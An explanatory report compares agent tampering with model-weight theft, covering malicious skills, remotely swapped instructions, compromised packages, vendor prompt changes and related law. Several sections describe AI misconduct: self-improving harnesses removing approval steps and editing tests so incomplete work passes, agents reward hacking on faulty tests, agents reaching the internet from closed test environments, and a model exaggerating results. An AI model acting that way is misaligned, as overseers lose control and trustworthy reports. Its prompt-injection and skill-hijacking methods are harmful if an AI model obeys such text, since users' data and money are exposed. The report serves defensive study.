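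Seven in ten of the 6,309 skills had at least one consequential capability, such as reading files, contacting outside servers or using credentials. Half could run shell commands, which can do almost anything the user's account allows. The researchers also scored the damage each skill might permit. Of the 1,621 skills in the top two bands, 1,306 had a benign verdict. To check for missed threats, the researchers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found none. A reviewer who asks only whether a skill is malicious would approve four out of five of the most powerful skills, and would usually be right about their intent.

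Half of all skills can run commands, but some need to, such as those that repair software, so this doesn't show that half have too much authority. A better guide is the 776 skills, about 12%, that the researchers' scan flagged for extending the agent's authority beyond the task. A model also inferred the skills' capabilities from reading their files. When the researchers ran the skills, only about one in twelve used a shell, though a single session uses little of what a skill can do.

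A skill with broad authority becomes dangerous when someone else can steer it, even if its author did nothing wrong. In the sample, 628 skills combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A prompt injection in a web page could use that combination to leak data. The researchers saw no actual leaks.

Users can't easily see any of this before installing. A skill's author may list the tools it uses, but the list approves those tools in advance and doesn't limit the skill to them. In at least one major agent, listed tools run without a confirmation prompt, and the agent can still call unlisted ones. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers had such a list, and 457 of those lists understated what the skill could do.

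### Between review and use

In June 2026 a demonstration showed that a skill can pass review and turn hostile without anyone editing its file. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the news coverage to *The Story of Skills*, a report that Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR published on June 22. Their skill offered to build a web page for a brand using one of Google's design tools. The file contained no malicious code, but it sent the agent to an outside page that AIR controlled for set-up instructions.

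AIR submitted the skill to a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 GitHub stars. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository accepted it within days, and the skill then benefited from the repository's reputation. It also passed every skill scanner that AIR tried. AIR then changed the content of the outside page. Agents that used the skill followed the new instructions, which were harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

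According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR, which sells protection against this kind of attack, said the skill had reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Other parts of the story don't depend on AIR's word, because Hoppe found the submission, the review and the skill on GitHub, where the file was still available in September.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because what someone checks can differ from what the computer later uses. The reviewers checked the file and, at most, the page as it stood that day, but the page had changed by the time the agents acted on it. A checksum of the skill would not have detected that change, just as a checksum of the weights does not detect an edit to a skill.

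Many add-ons depend on outside pages in this way. SiliconANGLE reported that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million total installations, that drew instructions from unverified sources. Most of those sources may be honest. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, offered a skill that checked for new versions of its own instructions every few hours and downloaded them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the site's operator could have used this to take control of 1.5 million users' agents. They don't suggest that it did, but each of those users was relying on the operator's future conduct and the security of its website.

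Sometimes the skill's author has no connection with whoever controls the page. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security firm Manifold Security found scams at web addresses that people had written into skills and other files as placeholders. Skills can also depend on outside software. Of the 2,871 skills in *Beyond Maliciousness* that did, 99% failed to specify a fixed version of at least one component, so a later release could change what the skill does. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four leading coding agents that let an attacker replace an approved plugin even when its version was fixed.

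### The supply-chain objection

A skeptic could reply that this is ordinary software supply-chain crime. Criminals have long planted malware in the public registries where programmers get code, such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). On this view, skills and tool servers are one more kind of package, and existing ways of handling bad packages should be enough.

Much of the evidence supports the skeptic's view that these are ordinary software supply-chain attacks. Guo and colleagues compared a malicious PyPI package with a malicious calculator skill and found that both used functionally identical code to give an attacker control of the computer, with only the attacker's address changed. The fake cryptocurrency servers would have worked against any program that launched them. Invariant Labs itself compared changing a tool after approval to an old problem on PyPI, and Beurer-Kellner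 and colleagues compare today's skill marketplaces to the early years of npm and PyPI. The criminals' methods of gaining trust, such as borrowed names and delayed attacks, are also familiar.

It is less clear how often real attacks rely on directing the model. Guo and colleagues report that prompt injection was nearly absent from their 703 skills, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found it in 91% of their 76. The results may differ partly because the two studies label attacks differently. A fake prerequisite, for example, is a false statement in plain text that leads an agent to install malware. Guo and colleagues count most such cases as impersonation of a software component, but they also use one to illustrate how phishing, which deceives people, carries over to agents. However these cases are labeled, their payload was mostly conventional malware, and text helped deliver it.

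Text also allows some attacks that have no close equivalent in ordinary packages. A malicious package has to run code before it can interfere with other software. In the email test, the hostile tool's description changed what the trusted tool did without the hostile tool having to run any code. A skill that contains no code can likewise direct the agent to misuse programs already on the computer.

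A code scanner can look for known malicious programs, but AIR's skill contained only ordinary set-up advice. Hoppe observes that an honest author could have written the same text, and that only the address was wrong. Etteib and colleagues explain that most defenses against prompt injection try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, but a skill consists of instructions, so a malicious instruction appears among many legitimate ones and carries the same authority.

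Malicious instructions are less reliable than malicious code because a model may not follow them. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills and tested them with a real coding agent, 94.5% of those that relied on code behaved as intended, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on instructions. A better model might lower the success rate for instructions, but it would do little about malicious code that runs as soon as someone installs it.

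The skeptic is therefore right about most of the crime that researchers have confirmed, but wrong about the remedy. The kitchenware shop can treat a skill's scripts like any other software it installs. But the skill's written instructions need a reviewer who knows what the agent is supposed to do, because an instruction such as "refund the whole order" could be theft or correct policy, depending on the shop.

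## Orchestration code, system prompts and permissions

An agent with trustworthy tools and skills still depends on the software that runs it. Orchestration code is the part of the harness that runs the loop of steps and coordinates several models or agents. Vendors can change this code, the system prompt and the permission settings, and so can attackers who get into a vendor's supply chain. Some agents now rewrite them too.

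### What this layer decides

The harness gives the kitchenware shop's agent its standing instructions, and it can allow a proposed refund, block it or hold it for a supervisor. It also controls how much of the earlier conversation is kept, whether a warranty question goes to a second agent, and when the job ends. Stopping the agent too early can leave a customer without a refund, while letting it run too long can cause it to issue the refund twice.

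Products make these choices differently. Liu and Han note that mini-SWE-agent stops when the history outgrows the model's context, whereas Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history and continue. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes magelab, a harness that runs several agents at once. A run ends when no agent has a task or message waiting, or when time runs out. One settings file specifies each agent's model, role, tools and first task, and which other agents it can contact, so an edit to that file can reorganize the whole team.

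### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop could try to stop its agent from deleting customer records by writing "never delete customer records" in the system prompt, or by giving the agent a database account without delete permission.

Like the rule against emailing customer data, a prompt instruction not to delete records only makes a violation less likely. If the agent still has a one in 100,000 chance of deleting something at each step and takes 20,000 steps a day, it will delete something about once every five days. If its database account doesn't have permission to delete, the model may propose deletions just as often, but the database will reject them all.

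NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* divides these into behavioral controls, which influence what an agent tries, and infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. A check in the harness falls between the two. It can block a call whatever the model outputs, but anyone who can edit the harness can remove it. NVIDIA argues that a layer designed to be modified can't reliably enforce controls against its own modification. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it offers a product that enforces limits from outside the harness, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

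| Where the shop puts the rule | What would have to happen for the agent to delete a record | Who could remove the rule |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model proposes it | Anyone who can edit the prompt |
| Approval check in the harness | The model proposes it and a supervisor approves | Anyone who can edit the harness |
| Rights of the database account | The agent obtains a different account | The database administrator |

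Enforced limits can also fail. NVIDIA cites reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026 that agents running with reduced safeguards went beyond their intended boundaries. In some cases, the agents found an unexpected path from a closed test environment to the internet.

A limit can also be too narrow. An account that can't delete records but can edit them could still overwrite every one with blanks. And much of what the shop wants from its agent, such as looking carefully at a photograph or asking for help when unsure, has no matching permission. That caution has to come from the model's training and from written instructions, which are easy to change.

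### Changes by the vendor

Three times in 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed misbehavior by its chatbot Grok on instructions or code outside the model. Grok's reply bot on the social network X is simpler than most agents, but its system prompt works the same way.

In February, users found a line in Grok's published prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI executive Igor Babuschkin attributed the line to an employee who had come from OpenAI, and that xAI removed it after users pointed it out.

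The second case came in May, when Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI attributed the replies to "an unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to prevent employees from editing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person or explain how the review had failed.

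On the night of July 7, xAI changed some code that fed into its Grok bot, and the change brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Grok then produced antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a statement that Wccftech quoted, xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

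These explanations all come from xAI, which had reason to blame a bad prompt rather than a bad model. The weights also mattered more than the July statement implies, because a different model might have refused to follow the same instructions. xAI's published prompt history didn't settle the question either. The company was updating it by hand, and Willison noticed that it was missing one of the lines xAI blamed in July.

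Most vendor changes attract no such attention. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted releases of five open-source coding harnesses and found averages of 1.5 to 18 a week. VS Code, a popular code editor, averaged 0.8 over the same period. Some of the harness releases appear to be preliminary builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but the paper identifies only 43 stable versions, or about 1.5 a week. Even at that rate, a deployer that took a month to test each version would always be several versions behind. Users may not know there is a new version to test, because Qwen Code can install updates without prompting them.

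Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive versions of Qwen Code with one fixed model on 50 repair tasks, twice each, to isolate the effect of these updates. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later versions used nearly twice as many tokens. Every change that the researchers linked to a decline in quality had passed the project's automated checks. They measured only task success and token use, so a release that removed a request for confirmation could leave both figures unchanged or even improve them.

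### A compromised supplier: LiteLLM

A harness includes code from many outside packages, and its vendor may not have read all of it. LiteLLM is a widely used package that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python package registry. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched the user's machine for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, then sent them to a web address that the company behind LiteLLM didn't own.

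The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that had itself been compromised. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that their automated build system ran Trivy without specifying a version. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived credentials that LiteLLM used to publish releases. The attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. The public source code never changed, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

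LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute. Over the longer period the rate is about 780 a minute, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installs take whatever version is newest. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, since one company's build system may download a package many times a day.

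A bug in the attackers' malware helped expose them. According to the security company Trend Micro (2026), the bug started endless copies of a process and crashed the infected computers. Better-written malware might have stayed hidden longer.

The malware stole credentials, which would let a thief act with an agent's authority. Both versions also carried malicious code in LiteLLM's gateway, which relays requests to models and returns their answers. Code there could alter an agent's context or rewrite the model's reply before the rest of the harness received it. The incident is therefore good evidence that outsiders can reach this layer in many deployments at once, but none of these accounts reports that the malware changed what any agent did.

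### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some developers let software improve the harness automatically. An agent or a separate optimizer proposes a change to the prompts or code, runs the new version on test tasks and keeps it if it scores higher. If *U(h)* is the measured score of harness *h*, the optimizer adopts a new version *h′* when

U(h′) > U(h)

Suppose the agent loses time whenever it asks a person for confirmation, and the score counts only finished tasks. Removing the confirmation step then raises *U*, so the optimizer keeps the change even if nobody intended it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), which presents a system of this kind, warns that the agent may remove safety restrictions written into its harness. It recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness and reviewing the new code before use. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*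 (2026), a survey, likewise advises keeping permission boundaries, audit logs and scoring software where these edits cannot change them.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined published runs from four self-improving systems and one automated research system for changes that broke a rule the agent should have kept, such as staying within its authorized access or recording results accurately. An auditing model flagged such changes in 18% to 85% of each system's improvement rounds. In the two systems with the longest runs, some changes from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent, 80 to 100 rounds later.

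Those percentages are rough. When Wang and colleagues planted known edits, the auditor missed a quarter of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. A single round can contain many edits, so false alarms may account for some of the flagged rounds, but they are unlikely to explain the highest rates.

An agent can also loosen its own limits outside formal optimization. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that leading coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and settings. It gives the hypothetical example of an agent that edits a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. A log that labeled all three edits "self-improvement" would not show that the last two changed what the agent can do. The risk grows if hostile material can influence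 the edits. In *HarnessRisk*, attacks succeeded most often when the user had asked the agent to change settings.

### How the arrangement of agents changes conduct

A harness that coordinates several agents also determines which agent does what and which agents can see each other's work. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders that could not contact one another. One task was to write a program that selects which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient.

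No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treated nobody else. The experiment therefore tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or even from how the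 same team behaves on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Coders kept to their own modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. The researchers then tried different arrangements. In one, the manager named a coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. In another, the manager first wrote a document setting out the safety requirements.

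The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the plain team, in percentage points averaged over the five models. The last column shows the gain that remains after adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the plain team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
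| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The adjustment removes most of the safety lead's benefit, which suggests that the lead helped by getting someone to test and repair the program. It barely affects the document's benefit, so the document probably made each coder more cautious instead. The adjustment can't prove either explanation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which teams ran tests.

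Naming a lead worked inconsistently on two of the five models. The combination was the most reliable across tasks. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

Agents can also learn bad behavior from a shared record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and prohibited writing code merely to satisfy a test, so agents that wrote such code had cheated.

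When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a file listing each teammate's previous submission. The harness automatically marked a submission as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those agents were not sorted at random, and some problems may be easier to cheat on than others. In a later experiment that controlled what the record contained, adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% starting rate was much higher than 7%, probably because agents read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate test, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. Someone could add the sentence to a system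 prompt just to explain how code is accepted.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After these early warnings, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after later ones.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, seeing the cheat made little difference to how it handled the next problem. A deployer can reduce this risk by changing either the model or the record it sees. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

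### An authorized update that makes an agent less cautious

Suppose the vendor of the shop's harness releases an update. The old system prompt required the agent to consult a supervisor whenever a photograph didn't clearly show the damage. Because customers had complained about waiting, the new one has instructions to settle those claims without a supervisor. The vendor's product team approves the change, and the shop's computers install it automatically. Over the next month, the agent pays more false claims.

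The vendor had authorized the change, so there was no breach of integrity. Access controls and signatures would have worked correctly and let the update through. A security engineer might still call the unsafe default a vulnerability, since fraudsters will soon learn to exploit it by sending blurry photographs, but it didn't result from a security failure.

Whether this counts as a governance failure depends on who made the decision and what they knew. The vendor had authority over its product, but the shop bears the losses, and nobody at the shop decided to accept them. The shop might have missed the change even if it had tested the update. In Tallam's small experiment with an edited self-description, the agent's score for acknowledging uncertainty fell from 7.0 to 4.0, and its score for favoring immediate action rose from 3.0 to 6.0, while its score for matching its current instructions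 stayed at 7.0. Both versions would pass a test of whether the agent follows its instructions, so the shop would need to run the old and new versions on the same claims and compare the decisions.

If a manager had done that, found that the update would cost $400 a month in doubtful refunds but save thirty hours of staff time, and approved it, neither kind of failure would have occurred. Gringras found that forceful instructions to check for bias made one model much less accurate, so more caution is not always better. But the shop can make this choice alone only because it bears the loss. A hospital that accepted more missed sepsis cases to save money would be imposing the risk on its patients, and a manager's approval would not be enough to justify that.

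By xAI's account, the May change to Grok was a security failure, because someone evaded the review process. The July 7 update was a governance failure, because xAI made the change itself and didn't foresee the effect. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had also changed Grok's instructions around that time so that it would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. That change was deliberate, and people who object to it are disagreeing with xAI's policy.

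A series of small updates is harder to judge. Tallam warns that individually reasonable changes can add up to behavior that nobody authorized. If each of ten updates cuts the share of doubtful claims that reach a supervisor by a tenth, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original share remains. A reviewer who compares each version with the last sees a modest change each time. To see that nearly two-thirds of the supervision is gone, the reviewer has to compare the current version with the one the shop first approved.

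## Stolen weights and altered agents compared

A single false memory entry or hostile skill can turn an agent against its owner, but specialists don't clearly rank this problem above or below the theft of weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank areas of work by importance. A strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, permission frameworks for agents third, tamper-proof hardware for weights eighth, and a risk framework for agents tenth. When the same people ranked areas by cost-effectiveness, the risk framework for agents rose to fourth, and none of the top six was specifically about guarding weights.

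These rankings show where experts think more work would help, not which failure is worse. Some of the paper's authors also have a commercial interest in the results. Three work for a company that assesses AI labs' security, and another co-founded one that makes tools for monitoring agents.

### How the two failures differ

| | Stolen weights | Altered agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way past the developer's defenses, then chips to run the file | A message, a skill, a software package or an employee's login |
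| Systems affected | Whatever the thief uses the model against | One deployment, or thousands through a shared registry |
| Chance of noticing | Low once the copying is over | Moderate, if someone compares the agent with an approved version |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | The change, usually; the agent's actions, often not |
| Worst plausible harm | A hostile state gains the most advanced abilities, with no refusals or monitoring | Theft or sabotage of anything the affected agents can reach |

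Copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a checksum can't reveal the theft. The developer has to catch the copying as it happens or find traces of it in the logs. An alteration to an agent usually has to stay on the deployer's systems to keep working, which gives the deployer more chances to find it.

Finding an alteration also does more good than discovering a theft. Suppose an alteration costs each of *n* deployments an average of *ℓ* dollars a day until someone repairs it after *T* days. The total loss is

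n · ℓ · T

If 20,000 altered agents each cause $20 in losses a day, the total after ten days is $4 million. Deployers who find the problem in five days halve that loss. A developer that discovers its weights were stolen, however, can't stop the thief from using the copy, so the harm can continue until the model is obsolete.

The formula applies only if the damage builds up steadily. If an altered agent transfers a company's savings to a criminal in its first minute, repairing the agent early prevents very little of the loss. The company still has to recover the money, which is harder than restoring the agent's settings.

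### The case for weights first

A developer can't recall a stolen copy. While a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can correct it, monitor its use or switch it off. Silicon Sands News, an investor newsletter, reports that the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide for eighteen days, which wouldn't have stopped anyone running a stolen copy.

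A thief can also train the model further, at a small fraction of the original training cost, until it stops refusing the requests its developer trained it to refuse. The stolen weights don't include the developer's filters and monitoring. In the earlier notation, an attacker who poisons the shop's memory store controls part of *s*, while a thief controls θ and all of *s*. The thief can therefore write a new harness and give the model any tools the job requires.

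The most dangerous abilities come mainly from training. A good harness helps a model complete work within its reach, but a false memory entry won't teach a weak model to find serious flaws in well-tested software. An altered agent may run on a very capable model, but the attacker still has to get past that model's refusals and, at least if the model is hosted, the developer's monitoring. Refusals are less dependable than they seem, since Shao and colleagues found that memories of routine repairs nearly halved one model's refusal rate.

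Strict control of the weights also protects against sabotage at the developer. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor in an AI system to exploit in wartime. If the backdoor were in the weights, every deployer would receive it as part of the developer's genuine model, and none could remove it by cleaning up a memory store.

This case is strongest for models far ahead of anything people can legally download, because a thief gains less when a free model is nearly as good. According to Silicon Sands News, Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model repository Hugging Face, said in August that Chinese open models might reach the frontier by the end of 2026 or 2027. If he is right, a stolen copy of today's best public model would soon lose much of its value. A model that a developer keeps for its own research could be further ahead, so its theft would matter more.

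### What an altered agent already has

Someone who steals a model doesn't get anyone's passwords, customers or bank account, and still has to break into each target. An altered agent already has access to its target's systems, through credentials that its deployer issued, and its colleagues expect it to act. For example, a shop's agent that handles refunds can pay them out on its first day under an attacker's influence, and the payments will look like its usual work.

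A malicious skill in a shared registry can reach thousands of deployments, each with its own credentials. The attacker has less choice of targets, because the skill reaches whoever installs it.

An attacker who alters a deployed agent also needs no computing cluster, since the victim pays to run the model. This advantage is limited, because a well-funded criminal group that stole the weights could rent enough chips to run one copy. A 2-terabyte weights file fits in the memory of ten chips that hold 200 gigabytes each, and running the model takes somewhat more than that. Running thousands of copies at once would be much harder for a gang, though not for a major state.

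Researchers have confirmed hundreds of malicious agent skills, and compromised packages have reached real deployments, whereas estimates of weight theft rest largely on expert judgment about what attackers could do. Tampering is therefore the more likely problem for almost any business, but the theft of a very capable model could do much more harm than tampering with nearly any single deployment.

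### Models that anyone can download

Once a model's weights have been published, a deployer can no longer keep them secret, but it can still protect the integrity of its copy and the changeable parts of the system around it.

Some downloaded model files can run malicious code when a program opens them. Developers have often distributed models in pickle, a Python format that makes this possible. In early 2024, according to Silicon Sands News, a researcher at the security company JFrog documented more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited this weakness. A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights as plain data that cannot run. By April 2025, Hugging Face and the company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged problems in 51,700 models, though according to the newsletter these flags are leads to investigate, not confirmed attacks.

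Deployers can check a model file against the publisher's checksum and signature. A match proves that the copy is the one the publisher released, but not that the model is safe. Someone could have trained it to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, and nobody can find such behavior by reading billions of weights. Silicon Sands News reports that no public evidence has established a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model.

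Many people download a modified version of a model instead of the original. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. A derivative with retrained weights won't match the original's checksum, so the deployer also has to trust whoever modified it. Compressing a model to fit cheaper chips also changes the file, and can change the model's answers. A deployer who does this should test the compressed model and record a new checksum for it.

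A downloaded model has one advantage for integrity, which is that nobody else can update the shop's copy, whereas the developer of a hosted model may replace or retire it. But the shop loses the developer's monitoring and has to do its own.

The case for guarding weights also bears on whether developers should publish them. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and write a new harness, as a thief could. If that makes theft of a particular model intolerable, it is also a reason not to publish a model with the same abilities. Developers disagree about open models. Silicon Sands News reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for openness this summer and Anthropic's Dario Amodei for restriction.

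### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the exchange's incident report, which traces the attack to June. An engineer on the wallet team searched online for a developer tool and installed a version that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed the infection and replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.

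In September the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews with a company that didn't exist, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems that two wallet developers used. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers.

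Within four minutes, the hackers had drained 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets. They were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. By November 3, companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. So Binance could replace its compromised systems within days but could not quickly recover most of the money.

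The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. It is also uncertain how much the AI tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. He said the rest involved familiar methods, such as reusing credentials and exploiting an overly broad deployment permission, and that "none of it required a model". If he is right, the attackers might have reached the two developers some other way.

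EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reported on November 28 that Binance had loosened some permissions during this year's push to adopt AI, according to its co-chief executive, He Yi. A day later, InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reported her view that excessive access granted for internal AI tools may have contributed to the hack, and added that the final technical cause was still unknown.

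It is also unclear whether the attackers altered the AI tool. They may have changed its instructions or settings, or they may have only sent it requests from a trusted computer. In the second case, its configuration could have been exactly what Binance approved, and an integrity check would have found nothing wrong, though tighter permissions could still have helped. The theft is therefore good evidence that giving an agent too much authority is dangerous, but weaker evidence about tampering. The published account does not involve stolen model weights, so stronger weight security would not have prevented the attack.

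### The November 2025 intrusion report

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, to help break into computer networks. The group targeted about thirty organizations and succeeded in a few cases. It gave the model a false purpose for the work and ran the model inside the group's own software. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

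Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the operation had been, and some complained that the report contained too little technical detail for others to check its claims. Anthropic said the model sometimes exaggerated its results or made them up, which made it less useful to the attackers.

This case fits neither column of the table. The group could use the model as a customer and supply its own harness, so it did not need to steal the weights or tamper with anyone's agent. Perfect security for the weights and for other companies' memory stores and skills would still have left that route open.

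The case still supports part of the argument for guarding weights. Anthropic noticed the activity because it was running the model, and it could then ban the accounts. If the group had been running a stolen copy on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no records of the activity and no way to stop it. For the same reason, a lack of public reports about misuse of stolen models would be poor evidence that no misuse was happening.

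### Who pays for each protection

Different organizations provide most of the money and staff for these two protections. The model developer can't decide whether a $240 refund matches the kitchenware shop's policy. The shop can't improve the locks at the developer's data center, so spending a few hours a month reviewing its own skills and permissions takes nothing away from weight security.

At the highest level, governments may have to pay much of the cost of protecting weights. Nevo argues that AI companies will invest too little because they bear only part of the harm from a compromise, and because a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may fall behind them. He proposes small pilot facilities that would run models but not train them, followed by government-owned data centers that companies would help operate. The full-scale centers would cost tens of billions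 of dollars.

Deployers have a stronger financial reason to protect their agents when they bear the losses themselves. Binance, for example, has promised to cover its customers' losses, but it still loosened permissions in a hurry to adopt AI. The incentive is weaker when an agent's mistakes mainly harm patients or the public.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train models and also sell the harnesses that run them, so work on securing weights competes with work on securing agents for the same staff. Security engineers may have to choose between hardening the systems that hold an unreleased model and reviewing the next update to a coding agent. If the model has exceptional and dangerous abilities, protecting its weights should come first, because the company can withdraw a bad update but not a stolen file. For a model whose weights are already public, nearly all of that effort should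 go to the harness, apart from what is needed to protect the published file from tampering.

Securing the weights overlaps with securing the agent. Limited permissions, reliable logs and a second person's approval protect both. Developers also use agents to write code and run experiments on their own networks. An attacker who altered one of those agents might use its access to get closer to the weights, so a developer can't fully secure the weights while neglecting the agents on its network.

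## What present laws, codes and company policies cover

California and the European Union specifically require AI developers to protect model weights. They have far fewer rules about memory stores, tools, skills and harnesses, and most of those are voluntary or not yet in force. A law can still cover an altered agent because of the harm it does or the kind of work it performs. But the American state laws make the model's developer responsible for reporting that harm, and the developer may not know about the alteration.

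### California's duty to secure weights

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

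One of the framework's ten required topics is how the company uses cybersecurity to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. That covers both integrity and confidentiality. The law doesn't define "unreleased". The word probably means weights that the public can't download, but a narrower reading would leave out models that customers already use through the developer's servers.

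California's SB 53 requires a company to disclose its plan and follow it. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, explains that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company with only RAND's second level of security could therefore comply by describing its measures honestly and keeping to them.

None of the other nine topics mentions memory, tools, skills or the harness. But one is catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. To cover that topic, a developer that runs coding agents on its own network would almost certainly have to consider the agents' permissions. The law imposes no similar duty on a business that buys access to the model.

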